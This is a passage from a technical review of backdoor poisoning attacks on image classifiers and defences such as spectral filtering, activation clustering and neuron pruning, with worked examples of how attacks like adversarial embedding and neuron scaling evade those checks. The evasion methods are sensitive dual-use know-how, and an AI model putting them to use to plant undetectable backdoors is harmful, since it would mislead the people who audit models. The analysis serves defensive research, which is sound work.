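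The high success rates after retraining are unsurprising because many poisoned samples remained. On CIFAR-10, 1,051 of the 2,241 poisoned samples (46.9%) were left, about four times the 250 that were often enough for Tran and colleagues' attacks to succeed.

Tan and Shokri set ε from the true poisoned share, which favours the filter because a real defender wouldn't know that share. A defender who guessed 5% on CIFAR-10 and removed 7.5% of the images labelled "bird" would remove about 543 images. Even a perfect ranking would then leave almost 1,700 poisoned samples and probably a working backdoor. If she used the true share but did not know the target class, she would have to remove nearly half of every class. However, a defender who knows that CIFAR-10 has equal classes might become suspicious without the filter, because the bird label has 7,241 images and no other label has more than 5,000.

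### Which images the filter removed

These results could mean that the filter now removes clean and poisoned samples at the same rate, as random selection would. The calculation below uses the published figures to check this. Tan and Shokri do not report this calculation, and it assumes that they removed exactly 1.5ε of the target class, or 46.5% on CIFAR-10 and 69% on GTSRB.

It also needs the number of clean images in the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, and GTSRB has between 210 and 2,250, according to An, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *A lightweight network architecture for traffic sign recognition based on enhanced LeNet-5*. Tan and Shokri's GTSRB target class had 1,844 poisoned samples. If it also had 2,250 clean images, the poisoned samples would make up 45% of the class. Tan and Shokri used 46%, so the target must have been one of the largest classes.

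| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images in the target class | 5,000 | 2,250 |
| Poisoned samples in the target class | 2,241 | 1,844 |
| Poisoned samples left if the filter chose at random | 53.5% | 31% |
| Clean images removed if 46.9% of poisoned samples stay | 44% | 82% |
| Clean images removed if 68.5% of poisoned samples stay | 53% | 99.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the claim of equal rates is plausible. Removing samples at random would leave 53.5% of the poisoned ones, which is within the range that Tan and Shokri report. At the lowest value in that range, the filter would still remove poisoned samples at a slightly higher rate than clean images, 53% compared with 44%.

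On GTSRB, the claim fails for both architectures. Random choice would leave 31% of the poisoned samples, but at least 46.9% remained in every setting, so the filter must have removed clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones. With DenseNet, the calculation leaves almost no clean images in the target class. The exact number depends on rounding, but it can't be large if the filter removed anything close to the stated share. Removing 69% of the class at the upper end of the range would leave six clean images, while removing exactly 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples would leave about 65. If the class had only the 2,165 clean images that a share of exactly 46% implies, removing 69% would require more clean images than existed.

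A filter can do worse than chance in this way if the poisoned samples lie close together near the class average, because they then get low scores and the most unusual clean images get the highest. Clean photographs of traffic signs vary widely in distance, lighting and motion blur, as *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes. The poisoned share of nearly one half also makes the poisoned samples more likely to lie near the class average, because they pull it towards themselves. This explanation is a guess, since the removal figures do not show where the representations lay.

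*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a similar pattern for an attack in which the training images have correct-looking labels and no visible trigger. The filter flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. Random choice would have found about 17 of the poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the filter found none. The attacker did not control training, so poisoned samples can get low scores without adversarial embedding.

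Tan and Shokri's table of results does not include clean accuracy after retraining, which would show how much damage the filter did. Even with a standard backdoor, removing 69% of the GTSRB class takes out about 45% of the clean images along with nearly all the poisoned samples. After adversarial embedding, the class left by the DenseNet run would consist almost entirely of other signs with white squares, and a new network could learn little about the real sign from it. If the network then misclassified every example of that sign, overall accuracy would fall by about 6 percentage points, since the test set has roughly the same mix of classes as the training set. A defender who checked accuracy class by class would notice the problem but might blame the filter instead of an attacker.

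She could also run the filter again on the retrained network, whose representations the attacker did not shape. On CIFAR-10, poisoned samples would make up between 27% and 40% of the remaining bird class, and ordinary training should separate them from the clean birds. A second pass would probably work, since the filter removed nearly all the poisoned samples from standard backdoors when they made up 31% and 46% of the target class. On GTSRB, however, poisoned samples would make up at least 68% of the target class after the first pass. Even if the new network separated the two groups perfectly, the filter would remove the few remaining clean signs first, because they would be the outliers.

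## Filtering by activation clustering

Like the spectral filter, activation clustering filters the training set before retraining. It splits the images of a class into two clusters, rather than ranking them along one direction, and tests whether one cluster consists of poisoned images. Adversarial embedding can keep the clustering from separating poisoned images from clean ones. Even when the separation is perfect, some of the tests can fail if a large share of the class is poisoned.

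### The algorithm

The method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole training set and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image.
2. Group the images by the class that the network assigns to them. For training images, this is nearly always the label.
3. Reduce the activations in each group to 10 numbers per image with independent component analysis.
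4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means.
5. Test the clusters, remove any that seem poisoned, and train a new network.

The third step reduces the number of dimensions because distances become less informative when there are very many. Independent component analysis looks for directions such that an image's position along one is statistically independent of its position along the others. In practice, it favours directions along which the positions don't follow a bell curve, as happens when the images form two separate groups. Chen and colleagues found that it worked better than keeping the directions of greatest variance, and that 6, 10 or 14 components worked about equally well.

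K-means starts with two centres. It assigns each image to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Standard versions of independent component analysis also rescale the components to equal variance. This helps in the earlier example where the spectral filter followed brightness instead of the trigger, with 31% of the class poisoned and the clean and poisoned means 3.5 standard deviations apart. After rescaling, brightness has no more variance than the direction between those means. Separating the clean and poisoned samples would remove about 72% of the variance in that direction, whereas splitting the class at its mean brightness would remove only 64% of the variance in brightness, if brightness follows a bell curve. K-means should therefore split the class by poison, provided the reduction keeps the direction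 between the means. With a smaller gap between the means, or far fewer poisoned samples, it might split by brightness instead.

In the original experiments, all on standard backdoors, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean data almost perfectly. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, Chen and colleagues report that it put 99.97% of the images in the correct group, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs with 15% and 33% of the data poisoned, or on film reviews with 10% poisoned.

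They also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, with 99.9% accuracy, instead of splitting the class by digit. They argue that the network has to learn the difference between a 4 and the merged class, but does not need to learn the differences within that class.

### Testing the clusters

K-means returns two clusters even for a class without poisoned samples, so Chen and colleagues propose three tests to determine whether the clusters indicate poisoning.

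**Relative size.** Clean classes in their experiments split fairly evenly, 70/30 at worst, while poisoned classes split roughly in proportion to the share of poisoned samples. The defender therefore chooses the largest share she thinks an attacker could poison, and flags any cluster smaller than that. The open-source *training_filtering* module in trojanvision sets this limit to 35% by default. With this limit, she would wrongly flag a clean class that split 70/30. She would also miss the poison in Tan and Shokri's GTSRB target class, even if clustering separated it perfectly, because it makes up 46% of the class.

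Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, found no cluster-size limit that worked for every poisoned share. The method did well on handwritten digits at shares of 20% to 30% and badly below 10%. When the share was above the limit, both clusters passed as clean, even if they separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly. Above 50%, the smaller cluster is the clean one, so the test flags the wrong images.

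A recent experiment on CIFAR-10 probably shows the same problem. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, used a white 3×3 square as the trigger and a size limit of 35%. When 5% of the training set was poisoned, poisoned samples made up a third of the target class, and clustering caught 96.0% of them. When 10% was poisoned, they made up half of the class, and clustering flagged no images in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. The size limit would explain this if the clusters matched the true groups, which Tamang did not check. Spectral scores were also close to useless in those runs. Tamang does not explain why, but a likely cause is that the scores are squared, which works badly when the poisoned share is near one half.

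**Silhouette score.** For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its cluster and b its average distance to the images in the other cluster. The image's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the class's score is the average over its images. A high score means that two clusters fit the class well. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for a defender who has no clean data to compare with. In their experiments, ten poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and the clean versions of those classes between 0.07 and 0.11. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten without a false alarm, but nobody could have known that in advance.

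In **exclusionary reclassification**, the defender trains a new network without one of the clusters, then uses it to classify the images in that cluster. Let l be the number of these images that the network assigns to their given label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. She treats the cluster as poisoned if l/p is below a threshold, which is 1 by default. A network that never learned the backdoor should label a poisoned image of a truck "truck" rather than its given label, so l should be small if the cluster is poisoned.

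Chen and colleagues consider this the best of their tests. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. The test also shows the true class of the poisoned images, so the defender can correct their labels and continue training instead of starting again. On handwritten digits, continuing took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for starting again.

In those experiments, the poison for each target class came from at most three other classes. Tan and Shokri drew it from all the others, which makes p smaller. If a poisoned "bird" cluster comes equally from nine classes, and the new network labels a share s of it "bird" and divides the rest evenly among the nine, then l/p = 9s/(1 − s), and the cluster passes as clean once s exceeds 10%. The test can therefore fail even if the new network retains only a weak backdoor.

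It can also mislead a defender who leaves out the wrong cluster. If she removes the real birds, the only images labelled "bird" left in the training set are other objects with white squares. The new network would probably assign the real birds to other classes, so they would look poisoned too.

The defender can look at the images before removing anything. Chen and colleagues suggest displaying each cluster as a mosaic of thumbnails or as an average image. Adversarial embedding changes the network but not the images, so trucks and frogs with white squares would still be obvious in either cluster. An attacker who used a less visible trigger and correct-looking labels would avoid detection by this inspection.

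### Measuring the split

Tan and Shokri evaluated the split with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the two clusters with the true division into clean and poisoned images. It counts pairs of images:

- S is the number of pairs in which both images are in the same true group and also in the same cluster.
- G is the number of pairs in the same true group.
- K is the number of pairs in the same cluster.
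- N is the number of all pairs.

If clusters of the same sizes contained random images, S would be GK/N on average. The index measures how far S exceeds that value, relative to the excess for a perfect match:

adjusted Rand index = (S − GK/N) / ((G + K)/2 − GK/N)

For example, six clean images and four poisoned ones form 45 pairs, so N = 45. Of these, 15 contain only clean images and 6 only poisoned ones, so G = 21. If the clusters match the groups exactly, S and K are also 21 and the index is 1. If one poisoned image falls in the clean cluster, S = 18 and K = 24, and the index is (18 − 11.2)/(22.5 − 11.2) = 0.60.

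| Cluster the defender removes | Cluster she keeps | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 poisoned | 6 clean | 1 |
| 3 poisoned | 6 clean, 1 poisoned | 0.60 |
| 4 poisoned, 1 clean | 5 clean | 0.60 |
| 2 poisoned, 3 clean | 2 poisoned, 3 clean | −0.12 |

The last split is useless, and its index is slightly negative because S is a little below the random average. The two middle splits have almost the same index, but one leaves a poisoned sample in the training set and the other leaves none, so the index alone isn't enough to determine whether a backdoor will survive filtering.

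### The results with and without adversarial embedding

Tan and Shokri reduced the activations to 10 independent components and ran k-means with two clusters. They then removed the cluster with the higher share of poisoned images and trained a new network on the remaining images.

| Dataset and network | Standard backdoor: index | Standard backdoor: attack success after retraining | Adversarial embedding: index | Adversarial embedding: attack success after retraining |
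|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.998 | 1.9% | 0.0006 | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.979 | 1.7% | 0.182 | 76.4% |
| GTSRB, VGG | 0.997 | 1.1% | 0.642 | 74.3% |
| GTSRB, DenseNet | 0.997 | 0.0% | 0.271 | 91.4% |

Activation clustering separated poisoned samples from clean ones almost perfectly for standard backdoors. After adversarial embedding, the separation for VGG on CIFAR-10 was no better than chance. If the two clusters were roughly equal in size, removing either one would have left about 1,100 of the 2,241 poisoned samples.

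The other three splits still contained some information about the poison, but not enough to remove the backdoor. DenseNet had both a higher index and a higher attack success rate on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, so a higher index didn't reliably mean a weaker backdoor. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the table can't show the effect of the split alone.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox implements activation clustering in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module, and the module's documentation now refers users to Tan and Shokri's paper for the method's limitations.

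### How the experiment helps the defender

Tan and Shokri used the true poison labels to decide which cluster to remove. A real defender would have to find the target class and choose the cluster without those labels, and the tests for doing so would probably fail after adversarial embedding.

For VGG on CIFAR-10, the clusters were almost unrelated to which samples were poisoned. K-means tends to split a class without distinct groups into fairly equal parts, so the relative size test would probably find nothing. The silhouette score would probably also be low, because the clean and poisoned representations overlap. In exclusionary reclassification, the new network would learn the backdoor from the poisoned samples in the remaining cluster. It would then label the excluded poisoned trucks "bird", and the excluded cluster would look clean. Tan and Shokri similarly point out that this test assumes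 the new network has no backdoor.

A defender who trusted these tests might remove nothing and leave the original backdoor at full strength. The success rates of 74.3% to 96.2% would therefore probably have been higher if the experiment had included the choice of cluster.

The selection also matters for the standard backdoors. On GTSRB, clustering separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones nearly perfectly, but the poisoned cluster exceeded a 35% size limit. The low success rates in the table show that the poison could be separated, but a defender relying on relative size might still have left it in place.

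As with the spectral filter, the defender inspects a network that the attacker trained, which makes the experiment harder for the defender. Chen and colleagues considered whether an attacker who could only alter the data could evade their method. Such an attacker would need poisoned images whose activations resemble those of the target class under any architecture and settings the defender might choose. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to make such images, and adversarial embedding doesn't provide one because it requires control of the training.

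### A fairly good split that leaves the backdoor

On GTSRB, the adversarially trained VGG network had an index of 0.642, but the retrained network still classified 74.3% of triggered images as the target class. The index and the size of the class give a rough limit on how many poisoned samples remained after filtering. Tan and Shokri do not make this calculation, which assumes that the index covers only the target class.

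With 46% of the class poisoned, an index of 0.642 means that about 10% of the images, or roughly 400, were in the wrong cluster. Some may have been clean signs that the filter removed by mistake. Even if all 400 were poisoned samples that it missed, the filter removed at least 78% of the 1,844 poisoned samples. In the same setting, the spectral filter left 1,004 poisoned samples, and the attack success rate after retraining was 90.3%. Clustering removed far more of the poisoned samples, but the success rate after retraining was only 16 percentage points lower than with the spectral filter.

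A few hundred poisoned samples can easily be enough to install a backdoor. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the CIFAR-10 training set, installed a standard backdoor. The number needed varies with the network and the training. With Tan and Shokri's standard backdoor in VGG on CIFAR-10, the spectral filter left 54 poisoned samples, and the success rate after retraining was only 1.5%. A filter has to remove 96% of 1,844 poisoned samples to leave 75.

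Removing a higher percentage of the poisoned samples may still not be enough if the attacker started with more of them. In experiments on spoken commands, *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) found that a few dozen poisoned recordings sharply raised the attack success rate. Removing 99% of the poisoned data in that study still left 54 poisoned recordings.

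The defender could run activation clustering again on the retrained network, as with the spectral filter. If about 400 poisoned samples remained in the GTSRB class beside some 2,165 clean signs, they would make up 16% of it. Chen and colleagues found nearly perfect splits at about that share, and a cluster of that size would be well below the 35% limit. The second pass would probably work, but only if the defender had removed the right cluster in the first pass. If she had removed the mostly clean cluster, most of the remaining class would be poisoned, and the relative size test would flag the clean signs.

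## Pruning neurons

A defender without the poisoned dataset can't use either filter, but she can try to find the neurons that carry the backdoor and prune them by setting their output to zero for every image.

The hard part of pruning is choosing which neurons to remove. Tan and Shokri tested a rule that prunes the neurons whose average activation changes most when the trigger appears. They attacked it with the discriminator and with a simpler targeted variant that shrinks the activations of the neurons the rule would choose.

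### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the rule as part of a defence that first reconstructs the trigger. The defender has correctly labelled images but knows neither the trigger nor the target class. For each class y, she searches for a colour pattern Δ and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Together they turn a clean image x into

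x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

so the pattern replaces a pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. The search minimises

L(f(x′), y) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images, where |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term favours patterns that send images to class y, and the second favours small ones. The weight λ, which is unrelated to the discriminator's λ, changes during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

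Making a clean network classify every image as a bird takes a large pattern. If "bird" is the target class of a backdoor, a small square is enough, so the mask for that class is unusually small. Wang and colleagues measure how far each mask's size lies below the median, relative to the typical deviation, and flag a class if the result is above 2. In their tests, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. On GTSRB, with a white 4×4 square as the trigger, the search found a pattern in the same corner with a mask size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the real trigger.

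### Ranking neurons by their change in activation

The defender now runs clean images through the network with and without the reconstructed trigger. For each neuron n in a chosen layer, she records the mean activation c_n on the clean images and b_n on the triggered ones. She then prunes the neurons in descending order of

|c_n − b_n|

and stops when the network no longer responds to the reconstructed trigger.

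On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues had to prune about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer to bring the attack success rate close to zero, which lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. Yet the backdoor worked when only the top-ranked 1% of neurons in that layer were left on. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still produce the target class after the top ones are pruned.

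How well pruning works depends heavily on the layer. In a face recognition network whose second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, pruning that layer cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.6% but reduced accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%, because many neurons were used for both the backdoor and the ordinary task. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better. In all four networks backdoored by poisoning the training data, it brought the success rate below 1% while removing at most 8% of the layer's neurons and reducing accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

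Pruning also works only if the reconstructed trigger activates the same neurons as the real one. In two other face recognition networks, where the attacker had designed the triggers to excite particular neurons, the reconstructed and real triggers shared few of their top neurons. Pruning 30% of the neurons in one of these networks reduced the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

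### Pruning dormant neurons

A year earlier, in *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) had proposed a way to rank neurons without a trigger. It builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons fire only when the trigger is present. The defender runs clean images through the network, prunes the least active neurons first, and stops when accuracy falls below a limit she set.

Liu and colleagues describe three rough phases of pruning. Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered images, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that respond only to triggered images, which weakens the backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean images. Finally, it removes neurons that the network uses to classify clean images, and accuracy drops.

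In three test networks, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply once the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. If the defender stopped pruning when accuracy had fallen by 4%, the success rate dropped from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack is harder to defeat because any misclassification counted as a success.

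The same paper shows that an attacker who controls training can evade this ranking too. The attacker trains a network on clean data, removes its dormant neurons, and trains the smaller network on the poisoned data, so the backdoor and the ordinary task have to share the remaining neurons. She then puts the removed neurons back with lower biases, which keep them dormant. The defender prunes these dormant neurons first, and when she reaches the neurons that carry the backdoor, removing them also damages the ordinary task. In the speech network, pruning enough to cut the attack's success rate to 13% now reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

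The remedy in *Fine-Pruning* is to continue training the pruned network briefly on clean images. Without pruning, this fine-tuning does little to a neuron that is dormant on clean images, because the loss on those images gives it no gradient. A neuron that serves both tasks does receive one, so fine-tuning can change it. The speech results show why the two steps belong together:

| Attack on the speech network | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning and fine-tuning |
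|---|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Attack with decoy neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |

The combined defence reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points in any of the three networks, but Wang and colleagues report that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of their GTSRB network.

### Scaling down the backdoor neurons

Tan and Shokri's targeted variant exploits the fact that the rule in *Neural Cleanse* compares raw activations. If a neuron's activations all shrink by a factor k, the difference that determines its rank shrinks by the same factor:

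|k c_n − k b_n| = k |c_n − b_n|

The attacker first trains a network with a standard backdoor and runs the pruning defence on it until accuracy has fallen by 8%. She treats the pruned neurons as the backdoor neurons. She then trains the network further on the usual classification loss plus a penalty, the mean squared distance between the network's representation of each image and a target representation. The target is the old representation with the activations of the backdoor neurons multiplied by k. In the experiments, k was 10⁻⁵ for DenseNet on GTSRB and 10⁻⁶ for VGG on CIFAR-10, and this second stage took 30 epochs.

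The backdoor can survive because C can give the weakened neurons larger weights. Scaling down only the backdoor neurons lowers their rank, which would not change if every neuron were scaled equally.

A made-up network with three neurons and two equally common classes shows the effect. One neuron responds to the white square, one to wheels and one to feathers. The score for "bird" is the sum of the square and feather neurons, and the score for "truck" is the wheel neuron. The activations are:

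| Image | Square | Wheels | Feathers | Bird score | Truck score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Clean bird | 0.1 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Triggered truck | 6.1 | 4.0 | 0 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Triggered bird | 6.1 | 0 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 0 |

The network classifies both clean images correctly and labels the triggered truck "bird". The attacker now multiplies the square neuron's activations by 10⁻⁵ and its weight in C by 100,000. All the scores stay the same, but the ranking changes:

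| Neuron | Clean mean | Triggered mean | Difference | Pruning order | Difference after scaling | Order after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 1st | 0.00006 | 3rd |
| Wheels | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2nd | 0.5 | 1st |
| Feathers | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3rd | 0.2 | 2nd |

Before scaling, the defender prunes the square neuron first. The triggered truck then scores 4 for "truck" and 0 for "bird", so the backdoor is gone, and clean images are unaffected. After scaling, she prunes the wheel neuron first. Clean trucks then score 0.1 for "bird" and 0 for "truck", so the network misclassifies all of them, and the lead of "bird" over "truck" on the triggered truck grows from 2.1 to 6.1. If she prunes the feather neuron next, the network labels everything "bird".

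The same scaling should make the backdoor easier to remove with the ranking in *Fine-Pruning*, which starts with the neurons that are least active on clean images. The scaling lowered the square neuron's mean activation on those images from 0.1 to 0.000001. In a real network, the scaled neurons are the ones whose removal disabled the standard backdoor and lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Pruning them should work about as well as before, unless the second stage of training moved the backdoor elsewhere. Tan and Shokri do not test this.

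If C is a single linear layer, a defender could also multiply each neuron's difference by the size of its weights in C. The square neuron would then score 0.00006 × 100,000 = 6 and return to the top of the list. The defender might also notice the huge weights without this calculation.

### Why the discriminator also protects against pruning

Training with the discriminator doesn't target any particular ranking of neurons. If triggered and clean images had the same distribution of representations, every neuron would have the same mean activation on both, and the ranking would contain no information.

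That can't happen here, because the rule compares triggered images with clean images of all classes, and a working backdoor has to keep those two groups apart. For a linear C, let w_n be neuron n's weight for "bird" minus its weight for "truck". On average, the trigger raises the bird score relative to the truck score by

Σ w_n (b_n − c_n)

A backdoor that makes the network classify trucks as birds will normally make this sum large, so the differences can't all be small unless some weights are large. The targeted variant relies on large weights. The discriminator provides another way to resist pruning, because training against it pushes H to place triggered images among the real birds. The neurons with the largest differences are then likely to be ones that the network also uses to recognise birds, so pruning them should damage the ordinary task.

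### The results in four settings

Tan and Shokri gave the defender the actual trigger instead of a reconstruction, and measured accuracy and attack success as the defender pruned more neurons from a hidden layer.

| Network and dataset | Standard backdoor | After the attacker's extra training |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Pruning failed | Excluded |
| VGG, GTSRB | Accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was gone | Excluded |
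| DenseNet, GTSRB | Backdoor gone for about 8 points of accuracy | Targeted variant: pruning failed |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor gone with almost no loss of accuracy | Discriminator: backdoor gone only when accuracy was down to 20% |

Pruning therefore failed on half of the standard backdoors, even though the attacker had not tried to hide them. Neither the network nor the dataset alone explains the failures, since each network and each dataset had one success and one failure. Wang and colleagues had succeeded on GTSRB with the same kind of trigger and a smaller network. Their experience with different layers suggests that pruning another layer might have worked better for VGG too, but Tan and Shokri don't report trying one.

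In the targeted network, accuracy fell steeply while the attack success rate rose. Tan and Shokri attribute the rise to the loss of clean neurons, which made the backdoor's signal relatively stronger, as in the example with the triggered truck.

The network trained with the discriminator resisted pruning less well, but it had lost most of its accuracy by the time the backdoor disappeared. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time, so a network with 20% accuracy is nearly useless. Misclassifying every bird would lower accuracy by at most 10 points, so the defender must also have pruned neurons that the other classes needed.

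### How far the evidence reaches

Giving the defender the true trigger makes the failures more convincing, because a poor reconstruction can't explain them. It also means the experiments don't test the first half of *Neural Cleanse*. A defender might still detect the backdoor from an unusually small mask and reject the model, even if she couldn't repair it by pruning.

Tan and Shokri report that 30 epochs of training with the discriminator were enough to evade the filters, but that evading pruning required 1,000, ten times as many as they used to train the original backdoored network. An attacker who hands over a finished model may be able to train for that long. The difference complicates the earlier comparison, because the only training length they list for VGG on CIFAR-10 is 1,000 epochs, and the near-zero clustering index in that setting may be partly due to the longer training. The other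 three networks trained for 30 epochs and still evaded both filters.

The published pruning curves cover the targeted variant only on DenseNet with GTSRB, and the discriminator variant only on VGG with CIFAR-10. Tan and Shokri also list training parameters for the targeted variant on VGG with CIFAR-10, but show no pruning curve for it. Because the two curves come from different networks and datasets, they can't establish which variant resists pruning better. They are also much weaker evidence than the filter results, which cover all four settings.

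The experiments show that an attacker can defeat pruning that ranks neurons by raw differences in mean activation. This result doesn't establish that pruning fails in general, and newer methods choose neurons or channels by other criteria.

Tan and Shokri also didn't measure the effect of fine-tuning after pruning. They expect the standard backdoor to need little of it and the network trained with the discriminator to need significant retraining, but accuracy immediately after pruning doesn't show how much accuracy a defender could recover. A defender could also stop pruning early and let fine-tuning weaken what remains of the backdoor. If the discriminator has pushed the backdoor onto neurons that clean images also activate, those are the neurons that fine-tuning can change. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later found that Fine-Pruning, which combines the two, cut adversarial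 embedding's 95.3% success rate by 84.5 points.

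## Hiding the separation with poisoned data alone

The main objection to Tan and Shokri's filtering results is that the attacker trained the network that inspected the data. In Tran and colleagues' procedure, the user trains that network herself, so an attacker who only supplies data can't add a discriminator to the training. Qi and colleagues answered this objection with two attacks that weaken the separation using only the poisoned images.

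### When the attacker's network inspects the data

Adversarial embedding suits an attacker who trains a model for someone else. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) assumes the same kind of outsourced training as Gu and colleagues. But a victim who outsources training still has the original images, which carry no triggers, so they contain no poisoned data for a filter to remove. The filtering results apply only if the attacker supplies both the poisoned dataset and the model, and the buyer uses that model to compute the representations.

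A buyer might do this to save the cost of training. The saving is small, though, because both filters normally end with training a new network on the remaining images. If she can afford that, she can probably afford to train one more network first and use it to inspect the data. Tan and Shokri's poisoned images would give that network a standard backdoor, which the spectral filter can remove.

Their results matter more to a buyer who inspects the data only to decide whether to accept the model, or who corrects the labels that activation clustering flags and then continues training the supplied model. Neither kind of buyer trains a network from scratch, so both depend on representations that the attacker shaped. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes more generally that defences applied before or during training depend strongly on the threat model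 and on the defender's access to data and activations.

### Triggered images with their true labels

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) anticipated the idea behind Qi and colleagues' attacks. Tang and colleagues first measured how far an ordinary trigger overrides the rest of the image. They put a trigger on 200 GTSRB images of a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The resulting network assigned the target class to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes and to 98.7% of images that showed the trigger on random content, so the trigger's effect depended little on the sign.

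The TaCT attack combines mislabelled images that carry the trigger with cover images, which also carry it but keep their correct labels. The mislabelled images all come from one source class and the cover images from other classes, so the network has to learn to respond to the trigger only on images from the source class. With 2% mislabelled images and 1% cover images, the backdoor worked on 98.0% of triggered images from the source class and only 4.7% of those from other classes. At a threshold that caught 95% of the infected classes, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean ones, compared with none under the ordinary attack.

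TaCT works only on images from the source class, and it hides its poisoned samples less well than it first seemed to. Qi and colleagues found that these samples still formed a visible group when the victim trained with standard data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the images.

Qi and colleagues instead draw triggered images from all classes. They give the target label to a random subset, which they call payload samples. The rest keep their true labels and serve as cover images, which they call regularization samples. One triggered truck may therefore have the label "bird" and another the label "truck", so neither the trigger alone nor the trigger together with the object's class predicts the label. To fit the data, the network has to combine the trigger with other details of each image, which ties the backdoor to the features it uses for ordinary classification.

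A made-up linear example shows why cover images weaken the trigger's signal. Suppose the ordinary features of a truck photograph put "truck" 5 points ahead of "bird". A standard backdoor labels a truck with the trigger "bird", so the trigger must add more than 5 points to "bird", and nothing in the data stops training from raising this to 15. A cover image is a truck with the same trigger but the label "truck", so on that image the trigger must add less than 5 points. The network can fit both trucks only if the trigger adds roughly 5 points and other details in the images decide the label. If the shift in latent space is proportional to the points added, the gap between poisoned and clean images shrinks to a third, and the variance it adds to the class shrinks to a ninth.

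This weakens the backdoor, since a new triggered truck now lies near C's boundary and may fall on either side. Qi and colleagues therefore use a stronger trigger at test time than in training. In the example, a trigger that adds 8 points would move most trucks across the boundary. The weaker training triggers also vary from image to image, so the payload samples scatter in latent space instead of forming one compact group. The full-strength test trigger never appears in the defender's training data.

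They built two versions. Adap-Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and Adap-Patch adds small patches.

### Comparing a class with the others

Tang and colleagues published TaCT together with SCAn, a filter that detects it. SCAn treats each representation r as the centre of its class plus a variation, and assumes the variation follows the same distribution in every class. This is plausible for traffic signs, because dim light or an odd angle should affect a stop sign and a speed-limit sign in similar ways. It is less obvious for classes as different as birds and trucks, although SCAn also did well on CIFAR-10.

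SCAn uses a small set of clean images to estimate S, the covariance matrix of the variation, which records how widely the representations spread in each direction. It then fits every class twice, once as a single group and once as two groups with separate centres. The score of a class is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_j)]

where the sum runs over the images of the class, μ is the centre of the whole class and μ_j is the centre of the image's own group. The matrix S⁻¹ expresses each distance in units of the normal variation in that direction. If the two groups match the n images' true division into clean and poisoned, and the centres are simple averages, the sum works out to

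J = n ε(1 − ε)Δ²

This is the same term the spectral filter relies on, but Δ is now in units of normal variation, so a direction such as brightness, in which all classes vary widely, no longer has an advantage. Two groups always fit at least slightly better than one, even in a clean class, so SCAn flags a class only if its score is far from the median score of all classes.

On GTSRB under TaCT, SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean classes at the threshold where activation clustering flagged 77.5%. In one test, a clean set of 0.3% of the data was enough for SCAn to work. It still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were contaminated. With a clean set of 1% of the data, it began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets.

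### Why SPECTRE needs a robust covariance

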